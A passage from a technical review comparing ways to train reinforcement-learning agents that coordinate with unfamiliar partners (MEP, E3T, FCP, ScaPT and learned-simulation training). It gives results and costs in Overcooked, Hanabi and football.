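Yan and colleagues derive E3T by splitting MEP's objective into task reward and entropy. An agent that maximises only the task reward is an ordinary self-play agent, and one that maximises only entropy acts uniformly at random. E3T mixes these two policies.

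At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a copy that would otherwise always take one action takes it 58% of the time and each of the other five actions 8% of the time. Its entropy is 1.35, three quarters of the maximum. But this is all individual entropy, because there is only one partner and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is therefore zero. The final agent never meets a partner with a different convention.

To help the agent adapt, Yan and colleagues add a network that takes the partner's last five states and actions and predicts its next action. On Coordination Ring, its predictions were correct about 54% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

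E3T scored 24 points higher than MEP when paired with the human proxy, and took about a tenth as long to train. Yan and colleagues also had 20 people play 600 games with the two agents. On average, they scored higher with E3T's agent, and more of them preferred it.

The prediction network probably explains much of this advantage. When Yan and colleagues added it to MEP, MEP's scores with other trained agents rose too. Wang and colleagues left it out of their version of E3T, which did worse than MEP in both Overcooked and football. Random actions alone are still far better than plain self-play with unfamiliar teammates. In Yan and colleagues' football test, self-play agents scored a goal in 79% of games with familiar teammates but only 7% with unfamiliar ones. Mixing in random actions raised the rate with unfamiliar teammates to 49% and lowered the rate with familiar ones only to 76%.

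E3T also needs tuning. Yan and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.5 on four layouts but to 0 on Forced Coordination, where the partner has too little room for random actions. But each trial takes about two hours and doesn't require a new population.

### Partners trained in a learned simulation

Loo and colleagues try to reduce the resources needed to train each additional partner. They train one agent together with a network that learns to predict what happens next in the game. Later partners practise mostly in this network's simulation, so they need fewer steps in the real game.

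The simulation is expensive to learn, so it saves steps only for a large enough population. Loo and colleagues give an ordinary partner 6 million steps. The last column below follows from that figure and their other budgets, in millions of steps:

| Layout | Simulation and first partner | Each later partner | Partners needed for a saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 60 | 2 | 15 |
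| Coordination Ring | 60 | 3 | 20 |
| Forced Coordination | 50 | 4 | 24 |
| Counter Circuit | 80 | 4 | 39 |

MEP might break even sooner, because the budgets for later partners include games with earlier partners that MEP doesn't need. The method exists to avoid those games. LIPO requires a new batch of games with every existing partner at each update, so the number of games rises steeply as the population grows. Loo and colleagues' method keeps the number of real games per update constant.

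The simulation works badly with the entropy bonus. Loo and colleagues trained final agents with eight partners and tested them with held-out partners from the same method. MEP's agent served 6.3 soups a game with ordinary partners and 3.4 with partners trained in the simulation. FCP's agent served 6.0 and 6.2, respectively. Loo and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate, because the bonus requires accurate action probabilities from every earlier partner in every simulated state.

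Counting only steps in the real game also leaves out the computation used for simulated steps. The method therefore makes most sense where real steps are slow or expensive, as with a physical robot.

### One network for all the partners

Hui and colleagues reduce the computation by having the partners share most of a single network. Each partner has only a small two-layer output network of its own. Running the whole network once gives every partner's action probabilities in the current state, which the entropy bonus requires.

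Their method, ScaPT, replaces the bonus with a term based on how much an action reveals about which partner chose it. If all partners are equally likely in a given situation, this quantity is

$$H(\bar\pi) - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} H(\pi_i),$$

the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It gives no credit for individual randomness. Since it is awkward to optimise directly, the program instead lowers the other partners' preference for whatever action one partner has just taken.

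Hui and colleagues' learning algorithm stores each partner's past games for reuse, which limits how many partners fit in memory. On a computer with 128 GB of memory and 48 GB of graphics memory, only one MEP partner fitted, and a population of one can't contain any differences. Under this limit, MEP scored 5.1 in five-player Hanabi cross-play, while ScaPT scored 11.1. Zhao and colleagues trained MEP with PPO, which doesn't need to store past games, so their version wouldn't face the same limit.

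ScaPT and MEP scored about the same when both used the shared network. With five partners in two-player Hanabi, ScaPT scored 20.8 in cross-play and MEP scored 20.1. With the 40 self-play agents, they scored 16.0 and 15.6, a difference well within the margin of error. MEP also did about as well with the shared network as with separate ones, and sharing made its training time and memory use grow more slowly with population size. A practitioner can therefore keep the entropy bonus and still save most of the time and memory.

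Sharing a network makes it easier for partners to become identical, as they did when Hui and colleagues removed the diversity term. Separate networks with different random seeds usually differ somewhat by chance, so a badly chosen weight on the diversity term may do more damage when partners share a network.

### Comparing the options

The table compares MEP with the cheaper routes, including FCP, which simply drops the bonus:

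| Route | Cost | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| MEP | 55 million steps for five partners, plus the final agent and the search for a weight | Some of the partners' skill |
| FCP with as many partners | The same number of steps, but no diversity weight to tune, and partners can train in parallel | About 7 points a game with the human proxy |
| MEP in a shared network | Time and memory that grow more slowly with the population | Little in two-player Hanabi; no results in Overcooked |
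| MEP in a learned simulation | 20 to 80 million steps, then 2 to 4 million per partner | Almost half the score with held-out partners |
| E3T | 1.9 hours, compared with 17.9 for MEP | Practice with rival conventions |
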